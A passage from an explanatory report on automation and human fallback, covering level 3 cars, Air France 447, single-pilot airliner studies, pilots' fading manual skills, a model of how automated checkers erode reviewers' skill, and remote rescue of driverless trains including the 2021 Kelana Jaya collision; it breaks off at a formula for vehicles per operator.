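By late 2026, the two carmakers that first sold level 3 in Europe were retreating from it. BMW does not offer it in the facelifted 7 Series because demand was weak, but is still developing it, according to Padeanu's (2026) *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that Mercedes has dropped it from new cars in the United States because it was too limited for real conditions. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from the German trade outlet Autohaus, describes both companies as leaving level 3 for now.

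A third carmaker, Stellantis, announced in February 2025 that its level 3 system was ready, then shelved it without putting it on sale. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) cites Mobility Global, a car-industry data firm, which blames high costs, few places to use the systems and too little use. At level 3, some responsibility also moves from the driver to the car, so carmakers face more testing and greater legal risk.

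Mercedes' hands-free system for motorways, which works at up to 130 km/h, reaches Germany at the end of 2026. A second system for the whole route, including city traffic, follows in the first half of 2027. Drivers must always be ready to take over, according to Ashby (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*.

Such a system can work in more places because the carmaker relies on the driver to catch its errors. The driver therefore has to supervise constantly again. People find this role harder to do safely, but the market has favoured it because it covers more of the journey and costs carmakers less.

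### Air France 447

An airliner's autopilot can return control to the pilots without warning. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. An alarm sounded only after the autopilot had disconnected.

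One of the co-pilots took the controls within seconds. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed by about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the stall aloud. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing everyone on board.

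The probes had cleared within about a minute, and until then, keeping the nose and thrust roughly where they had been would probably have been enough. The crew took back control almost at once but never understood what the aircraft was doing. France's accident investigators, the BEA, listed several causes in their 2012 final report, including the lack of a clear display that the airspeed readings disagreed and the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

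The accident shows that a second pilot in the cockpit and a third a short walk away cannot guarantee a recovery. It does not show how often such handovers go wrong. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

Flight 447 carried three pilots so that one could rest while two flew. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two on some long flights, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

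Zon and Roelen (2025) brought the results together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They described how two pilots handle situations ranging from a radio call to an engine failure, and worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

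Under the proposal, the pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time, about three times as long as the nap of up to 45 minutes that European rules already let one pilot take during a flight. After the nap, that pilot must have 20 minutes to recover before taking control.

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Research has found that it can last up to 35 minutes and that people judge their own recovery poorly. A pilot who has just woken should neither fly nor help with decisions until it passes. If there is an emergency during that time, the other pilot has to handle it alone and then brief a colleague who has missed up to two hours of the flight.

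Most pilots in one simulator experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period after waking. Several called it artificial, and participants thought it especially unrealistic when the captain was the one waking up. Zon and Roelen expect pilots to ignore such a rule in an emergency. Some emergencies leave no time for a recovery period. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask.

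The direct test of sleep inertia, which was very small, gave a more reassuring result. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested five crews of two in an A320 simulator. For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after a full rest period ended.

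Crews with a newly woken pilot took 1.2 minutes on average to release the first fire extinguisher, compared with 1.0 minute for the others. But one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. Fischer and colleagues had planned to study ten crews, each in both conditions, but could not recruit enough pilots to test any difference statistically.

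The test was also mild. The two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep. They had been awake for nearly four minutes when the fire started. Someone woken from deep sleep by the fire itself might do much worse.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, although they had started the test around dawn after a short night and could not have coffee. They were also reluctant to wake their colleagues, even when they recognised that the airport closure required it. This reluctance can add to a captain's workload. In the A350 experiment, pilots who called for help early in a developing medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited.

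**Noticing that a pilot is ill.** If the lone pilot loses consciousness, there may be nobody awake in the cockpit to notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with individual times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen use this as their benchmark and conclude that a monitoring system should do about as well.

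No available system reliably detects that a pilot is incapacitated. A camera may fail when the pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods of the cruise. A cabin attendant who checked every 15 minutes could find an unconscious pilot too late, and might not recognise subtler signs such as confusion. Zon and Roelen also consider a prompt that the pilot must answer, like a train's dead man's device, but it would have to avoid false alarms and not interrupt other work.

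Milder forms of pilot incapacitation may be common. According to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), surveyed pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes many tired pilots. The same report cites American accident data from the 1980s on more serious cases. In scheduled airline service, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely after all 51 incapacitations. The 32 cases in charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

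A pilot flying alone loses the cross-check that two pilots provide on each other's actions and decisions. In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was corrected only after the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, such as whether a figure is plausible, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions a judgement. A colleague can also miss an error, as happened on Flight 447, but that is a reason to improve cross-checking rather than give it up.

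Even a toilet break is a problem when one pilot flies while the other sleeps. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, about as long as the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in. If the lone pilot can't wait until the other has fully woken up, the aircraft has no fit pilot at the controls.

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA accepts this conclusion for current cockpits, within the limits of the research. It now wants manufacturers to develop better cockpit technology and prove its benefits with two pilots before anyone considers removing one.

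The failure to show that one pilot is as safe as two does not prove that flying with one is dangerous. The samples were small, and the 90-second benchmark comes from a single simulation more than 50 years old. Manufacturers had also not disclosed details of the systems they were designing to support a lone pilot and detect incapacitation, so the researchers could not assess whether these would work. Manufacturers could fill that gap by releasing the designs for independent testing. Until they do, keeping two pilots at the controls is reasonable, because passengers would bear the risk if the systems fell short.

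### What the machine must do if nobody responds

A level 3 car can reach a minimal risk condition without its driver, but a one-pilot airliner has no equivalent if its pilot doesn't respond. A slow takeover of the car therefore need not cause a crash, and the driver's response affects comfort and traffic more than survival. This is also a more realistic way to ask for a takeover, because a designer who knows that some people will not respond within ten seconds has to build a car that can cope with that.

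Where the car stops still matters. Regulation 157 requires it to choose the safest stopping place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself may stop in live traffic. A hard shoulder is much safer, so being able to change lanes improves the fallback as well as normal driving. Remote staff may be able to help once the car has stopped, but the car must still make the stop itself.

An aircraft would need to keep flying safely for up to 35 minutes to let the waking pilot recover fully, and to land itself if neither pilot could. Zon and Roelen require the automation to keep the aircraft under control from the moment one pilot collapses until the other takes over, and an autopilot to remain available after a system failure. An autopilot like the one on Flight 447 would not meet these requirements, because it disconnected when the airspeed readings failed. A fallback autopilot would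 need to hold a safe attitude and thrust without reliable airspeed.

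## Skills that fade when the machine does the work

The crew of Flight 447 took the controls within seconds, but they also had to work out which instruments had failed and what the aircraft was doing. Psychologists treat the manual and cognitive parts of this work as separate skills. A pilot's hand skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that a reading is wrong.

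Hand skills last longer than cognitive skills. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. Their hand skills had held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying while a computer does much of the mental work. They might keep their cognitive skills in practice by following the computer's work closely. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what such pilots can still do without the computer.

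### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

The participants were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, which used a NASA flight simulator. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request, but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

To test hand-flying skills, the researchers had the pilots fly on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. During the arrival and approach, the pilots did not stray from their assigned course, speed or altitude significantly more often with the automation off.

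The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, the climb away from the airport after abandoning a landing. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying on basic instruments, and two of 32 when using the flight director. These figures come from the paper's table, but a sentence in its text reverses the two conditions. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand skills were rusty but mostly intact.

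The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which they had all trained to do but no longer practised. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment.

The pilots had difficulty keeping track of the flight. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without such an error.

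Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
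| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not respond well. All five who did not compare their altimeter with the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed much as they had on Flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots trusted the false reading until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the other half had four to 13.

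Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than pilots who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. With the navigation computer on, their minds wandered 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it.

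Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Mind wandering could account for about 31% of the variation in navigation errors and 58% of the variation in stall warnings, the squares of those correlations. With only 16 pilots, these estimates are rough, and the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind wandering showed no significant link with errors in hand flying.

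Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the computer's work keep practising navigation in their heads, while those who daydream lose the skill. But pilots who are easily distracted may have kept the skill and been distracted during the test. The researchers also tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores for comparison. Given their training, most of the pilots could probably once navigate by beacon, but the study can't show how far or how quickly their ability fell.

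### Recent practice and hand flying

Casner and colleagues counted large errors, but studies with stricter standards find more decline in manual flying skills. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly an approach and a missed approach in a simulator on one engine, without autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest, though none had failed the licence check they took just beforehand.

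Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily on the task. The correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours. Total hours did not predict any measure of performance. The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand that month, and some had flown none.

Ebbatson compared dozens of measures, so a few of the significant results probably arose by chance, but the speed result was one of the strongest. The direction of cause is less certain, because pilots partly choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often. Ebbatson and three colleagues published a paper on the relationship in 2010.

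Comparing short-haul and long-haul pilots reduces this problem, because long-haul pilots make few landings however much they enjoy them. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers flew an approach by hand. Seven captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two first officers. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much larger aircraft.

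In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups to separate the effects of route type and rank: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

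These results are consistent with those from the 747 simulator. A pilot who rarely flies by hand can usually still keep the aircraft roughly where it should be, but less precisely than one who flies by hand every week.

### What practice rules count

The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest permitted visibility. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient.

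The basic requirement counts takeoffs and landings without specifying how much of them the pilot must fly by hand. The corresponding rule for commuter and charter flights, *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, counts only those in which the pilot alone handled the controls. Neither count covers the skills that were weakest in the 747 simulator, such as navigating without the computer or finding a false instrument reading.

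The long-haul captains in the 2014 study would have easily met the airline rule of three landings in 90 days. They had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, yet a quarter of them went outside the approach limits. Meeting the rule may keep a pilot from going completely without practice, but it doesn't guarantee skill.

To keep an active licence, US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). Every operator also takes an operating test and practises specified emergencies each year, on a simulator if necessary.

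An operator can work many shifts without seeing a rare fault, so shift hours alone would be a poor measure of their ability to deal with one. The test and the emergency practice partly fill that gap, but they can't show how an operator would handle a fault that nobody thought to include.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is the current US guidance on manual flying for airline pilots, though it is not binding. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and sometimes the entire flight. It advises captains to choose suitable occasions, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. It also recommends practice with different combinations of automation switched off, which can give pilots back the mental work of navigating as well as the handling of the aircraft.

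The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. The studies of recent practice link more practice to better flying but don't show how much is enough, so they don't support a particular quota. Compulsory manual driving for train drivers would also raise the question of how much is enough. The FAA also warns that well-known test exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill and recommends adding unexpected ones.

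Airlines can measure manual flying without setting a quota. Gan and Gan report that in 2016, three years after the FAA began encouraging pilots to fly by hand, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether its advice has changed anything, or whether the pilots who practise least fly worst.

### Skills lost and skills never learned

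Doctors who use AI to look for disease may have a similar problem. During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it in some procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Gan and Gan, a drop of about a fifth.

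The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed over time. Doctors may also have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. We can't tell these explanations apart from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Doctors who have stopped searching carefully might improve as soon as someone reminds them, but those who can no longer recognise a flat or partly hidden growth need practice. Testing the same doctors on the same recorded examinations over several months would rule out differences between patients. Introducing AI at different clinics in random order would help separate its effect from other changes over time.

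People who learn their job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning to use a software library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan report that the experiment showed AI assistance can affect what people learn, and that the outcome depends on how they use it. The experiment concerned learning something new, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

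Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with a refresher course, but someone who never had it needs full training. An employer can detect lost skill by comparing people's present scores with their earlier ones. Beginners have no earlier scores, so the employer has to compare them with people who learned without the machine.

As Bainbridge warned, experienced staff can hide the second problem for years. The 747 pilots had all trained in beacon navigation and flying on basic instruments before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to future pilots who get less of this training. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) also reports that pilots who have done a lot of hand flying in light aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits.

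### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of how an organisation might lose its skills. In one example, a company's staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. The company knows the checker will sometimes be unavailable, and decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice.

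The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. The company's evidence comes from three sources whose contributions add up:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is what people without special training can contribute, K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. Reviewers set their criterion so that they wrongly reject 5% of good changes. The earlier formula for the hit rate then gives the share of errors they detect:

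detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Gan and Gan calculated how much skill the company would keep with each of three checkers if it minimised the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors. The table shows the results after each checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Checker's contribution (G) | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill (K) | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
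|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and the company detects 99.3% of errors. Without the checker, d′² is 0.73, so d′ is 0.85 and the company detects 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that people without the special training would detect.

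The company lets skill decline because extra skill makes little difference while a good checker is working. If the reviewers' skill is 0.48, raising it by one unit increases detection by about ten percentage points with the weakest checker, but by only 0.2 points with the best one. The extra unit would add about 16 points while the checker was failing. But in the example, a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing each period, and people lose 15% of their skill in the same time. A failure comes after about 33 periods on average, and by then less than 1% of the skill gained from extra training today would remain unless the company kept renewing it.

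The company in the model makes this choice even though it anticipates the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over a long period that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During failures, though, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. The better checker is therefore worth having for its lower average, unless errors during a failure are so harmful that a low average is not enough.

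A company that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain skill. With the middle checker, a company that bears 30% of the harm from missed errors keeps 0.57 units of skill, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the first company detects 23% of errors and the second detects 50%.

A regulator or the company itself could set a minimum standard, such as being able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. In the example, this standard adds about 15% to the company's costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. The company can also be more cautious while the checker is down. If reviewers reject 20% of good changes instead of 5%, the company with the best checker initially detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. More work would be delayed or needlessly rejected, but for a short failure that may cost less than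 permanent training.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

In the table, new training starts to help in the next period. In practice it often takes longer, and a company that begins training only when the checker fails has to rely on its existing staff in the meantime.

In an example from Gan and Gan, the company needs at least one unit of skill to meet its standard, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the checker fails, existing staff must cover that period and the next three.

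If they start with exactly one unit, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. They meet the standard in the first period and miss it in the next three. To find the starting amount S that is just enough, their skill after three losses must equal 1:

S × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

S = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The company must therefore start with about 37% more skill than the standard requires. Skill then falls to about 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000 times the required level. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the company must start with 1/q^(L−1) times the required level.

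The reserve of skill a company needs grows quickly as training gets longer. If training took eight periods instead of four, the company would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the required skill. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to qualify, if outside experts can arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the failure quickly restores people's skill. A company that can safely suspend the work until the checker returns may need no reserve.

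### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace. A period has no fixed length, so the 15% loss could occur over a week or a year. The 21.5% is therefore not a forecast for any company that buys a good checker.

The main result depends on people and the checker being partial substitutes, so that a better checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker is working. But a tool that helps experts notice something they would otherwise miss may make their skill more valuable. Also, if reviewers are allowed to reject only a small share of good work, below about 2.3%, better evidence from either the person or the checker can make the other's evidence more useful while detection is still poor.

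Real reviewers may also make poor use of a working checker. The model assumes that they combine the checker's evidence perfectly with their own, so it leaves out automation bias. It also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If the checker fails silently, nobody starts retraining, and reviewers may keep trusting it.

Errors may also be more common when the checker is down. A major software change could introduce errors and disable the checker, and an attacker could wait for a failure before acting. The average miss rate of 8.8% would then understate the risk, because when the best checker fails after working for a long time, the company at first misses 78.5% of errors. A minimum standard for detection without the checker gives some protection, since it applies no matter when the checker fails.

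Nobody has yet shown that the whole process happens in a real workplace. Evidence from pilots and colonoscopy fits parts of it, but does not show how much a given reduction in practice affects how well people later detect errors, or how long they take to recover. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to different teams in random order and regularly testing how well they detect errors without it. Researchers could plant known errors in work that others had already verified. They could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to find out whether it replaces the lost practice.

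Such an experiment would need many test cases. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, the estimate of d′² has a standard error of about 0.8. A team that used the middle checker and stopped practising would lose only 0.37 in a period, so a single test could easily miss the decline. Researchers would have to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests. If detection stayed steady after practice fell, the model would be overestimating skill loss for that job. If detection got worse but a little training restored it, the company could keep the better checker and people able to replace it.

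## Staff who rescue driverless trains and cars from a distance

When an aircraft's computer fails, the pilot is at least on board, even if their navigation skills have declined. At GoA3, GoA4 and SAE level 4, the person who deals with a failure usually sits in a control centre and looks after many vehicles. For long periods, none of them needs help. When one stops, this person must find out where it is, what surrounds it and why it stopped, without having followed its journey.

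Driverless trains and cars are supposed to stop safely by themselves, so the rescuer has more time than a driver with ten seconds to take over a level 3 car. But a stopped vehicle can hold up other people, including ambulance crews, and moving it again can be dangerous.

### Advising a vehicle and driving it

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, relies mostly on remote assistance, in which people give advice and the car keeps driving itself. When one of its cars reaches a junction where the traffic lights are dark, it treats it as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software is uncertain, the car requests confirmation and waits. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that an assistant then judges whether crossing is safe and appropriate and replies, usually promptly.

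Remote driving takes longer. In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, Cogan and Milius (2023) tested it in a Berlin simulator with 13 students who knew about railway operations. In the scenario, a fault had stopped an automated train with no staff on board. Each student sat at a desk with a view from the front of the train, a route map, and readings for speed, traction and braking. They started the train, drove it on sight for about 9 km at 40 km/h, responded to a dead man's device at intervals, and stopped at a set place. At that speed, the trip takes about 13 and a half minutes.

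A remote driver has a narrower view than a driver in the cab, finds it harder to judge distances, and sees the picture after a delay. Cogan and Milius suggest showing the connection quality on the desk and perhaps lowering the permitted speed when the delay grows. Their questionnaires asked how the students liked the controls and displays, so the answers don't show whether a remote driver would see a person on the track in time.

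The delay affects a remote driver twice, once when the picture travels to the desk and again when the command travels back. The robotaxi developer Motional reported average delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to its staff and 80 milliseconds back, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A train at 40 km/h would travel about four metres in those 380 milliseconds. The same delay matters much less for a car waiting at a junction, although the traffic around it may have changed by the time the answer arrives.

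Companies do not entirely separate the two kinds of help. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo's assistants do not drive, but its Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Bad advice can be dangerous even when the vehicle does the driving. All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe guidance. But the report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's software did not catch the mistake. The report does not establish whether the assistant had an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture, though it raises both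 questions.

### The train operator and the people on site

Naumann and Brandenburger's *From GoA2 to Remote Operation* describes the German Aerospace Center's plans for the remote train operator. During a call, the operator drives the stranded train clear and may also diagnose faults and talk to passengers. Between calls, the operator plans, communicates with colleagues and monitors traffic across a whole area.

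Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that operators who only watch until something fails face much the same monotony as drivers at GoA2. However, professional drivers in the earlier simulator experiment reported less fatigue in the control-centre role. To reduce the monotony, Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich suggest giving train operators some of the dispatcher's work between calls, and perhaps some manual driving when nothing is wrong. In their prototype, the operator shares a room with dispatchers and traffic controllers, and a large wall display shows everyone the same picture of the area.

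This arrangement should help the operator who gets a call, because someone who has been following the traffic already knows which trains are nearby. But an operator who is busy with a dispatcher's task when a train stops must either drop that task or make the train wait. A railway would need to decide in advance who takes over the dropped task.

Some tasks still need a person on site. Cogan and Milius report that technical or legal obstacles may prevent railways from fully automating the evacuation of a burning train. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe a possible "train attendant plus" at GoA3, who would have extra tasks such as driving the train from a tablet during a disruption or fixing faults with a remote operator's guidance. This would avoid some of the long delays at GoA4 when technical staff have to travel to the train. But the attendant would drive only rarely, after something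 had already gone wrong.

Driverless metros already use staff to rescue trains. In Kuala Lumpur, workers called hostlers drive Kelana Jaya Line trains by hand after a failure, sometimes in a dark tunnel.

### The Kelana Jaya collision

On 24 May 2021, an empty train driven by a hostler collided head-on with a passenger train on that line. An investigation committee reported to the Malaysian cabinet on 9 June, and the next day the transport minister described the sequence of events, which Selangor Journal reported.

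Each train had two on-board communication units. At 6.26 pm, one of the units on Train 40 failed. The passengers had to get off at the next station, and the train set off for the depot under automatic control, using the other unit. At 8.13 pm that unit failed too. The train stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations, and the control centre could no longer control it.

Controllers ordered a hostler to drive Train 40 to Dang Wangi station, where staff could return it to automatic operation. They held Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC station and reserved the route for Train 40. The hostler should have driven south but went north, towards KLCC. He was supposed to report the number of each track section to the control centre periodically, which would have revealed the mistake. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reports that he did not.

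After holding Train 81 for about ten minutes, the control centre released it without confirming that Train 40 was back in automatic operation. The trains collided in the tunnel at about 8.33 pm, 20 minutes after the second failure.

The collision could have been prevented if the hostler had confirmed his direction before setting off, or if the controllers had insisted on position reports or kept Train 81 at the platform until they knew where Train 40 was. Automatic protection would normally make up for such lapses, but the committee recommended improving the electronic detection of trains in this condition. This suggests that the system could not reliably locate Train 40, so the control centre depended on what the hostler reported by radio.

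Prasarana, the state company that owns the line, blamed poor radio reception and the pressure of mounting delays. In Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021), its chief executive said the hostler and the control centre had followed the procedures at first, then abandoned them. The company had a motive to favour this explanation, but it fits a job in which one misplaced train delays every train behind it.

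The rarity of such failures also played a part. The official who led the investigation said the communication units seldom fail and that there should have been a checklist for such cases. Few hostlers or controllers can have had much practice with a train that had lost both units. But after the first failure, the control centre had 107 minutes' notice that one more fault would leave the train uncontrollable. Controllers could have used that time to go through the manual procedure with a hostler.

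The committee made 23 recommendations. Selangor Journal (2021) reports that two hostlers were to travel on manually driven trains in tunnels, one of them as a safety and compliance officer, carrying powerful torches and a checklist. Prasarana limited manual driving to 20 km/h, required the hostler and the control centre to confirm which way the train would go, and added a buffer zone that stops other trains farther away. It also began holding small emergency exercises every Sunday evening. The buffer zone is probably the strongest of these measures, because it can still protect passengers when staff under pressure skip a step.

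**Was the track at fault?** The committee found in 2021 that the company's maintenance was in order, but in April 2026 the Land Public Transport Agency upheld a fine of RM100,000 against the line's operator for poor maintenance. Bernama's *Rapid Rail Fined RM100,000 For Failing To Ensure Track Safety* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the "limb rail" was unreadable in both directions. The phrase is unclear, but it may refer to the markers that tell a driver which track section the train is in. The committee had recommended audits of the track markers, and the minister had said that there was not enough information about the section number. If the hostler could not read the markers, he was less likely to notice that he was going the wrong way, and his missing reports seem less careless. The 2021 finding may not contradict the fine, since the officials who announced it spoke mainly about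 the trains.

Reports also differ on how many people were hurt. Police counted 47 serious and 166 slight injuries on the night of the crash, according to Free Malaysia Today's *LRT trains collide ‘head-on’, 47 seriously injured* (2021). These add up to 213, so the police treated every passenger on Train 81 as injured. Free Malaysia Today's *Apad upholds RM100,000 compound on Rapid Rail over 2021 LRT crash* (2026) also gives 213. The Star's *LRT collision* (2024) gives 260, which equals 213 plus 47 and may count the seriously injured twice.

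According to the agency's 2026 statement, 65 of the 213 passengers were injured. The director of Kuala Lumpur Hospital gave a similar figure the day after the crash, saying that 67 passengers had come in and 61 had already gone home, Selangor Journal reported. About 65 is therefore the best-supported figure. Malay Mail describes more than 60 people as seriously injured, which is hard to square with so many quick discharges. Even the more common figure of 47 serious injuries makes sense only if "serious" includes people who could leave hospital within a day.

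### How many vehicles one person can look after

Remote operation saves labour only if each person looks after several vehicles. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for the number of robots one person can handle, which applies equally to trains, cars or software agents:

vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

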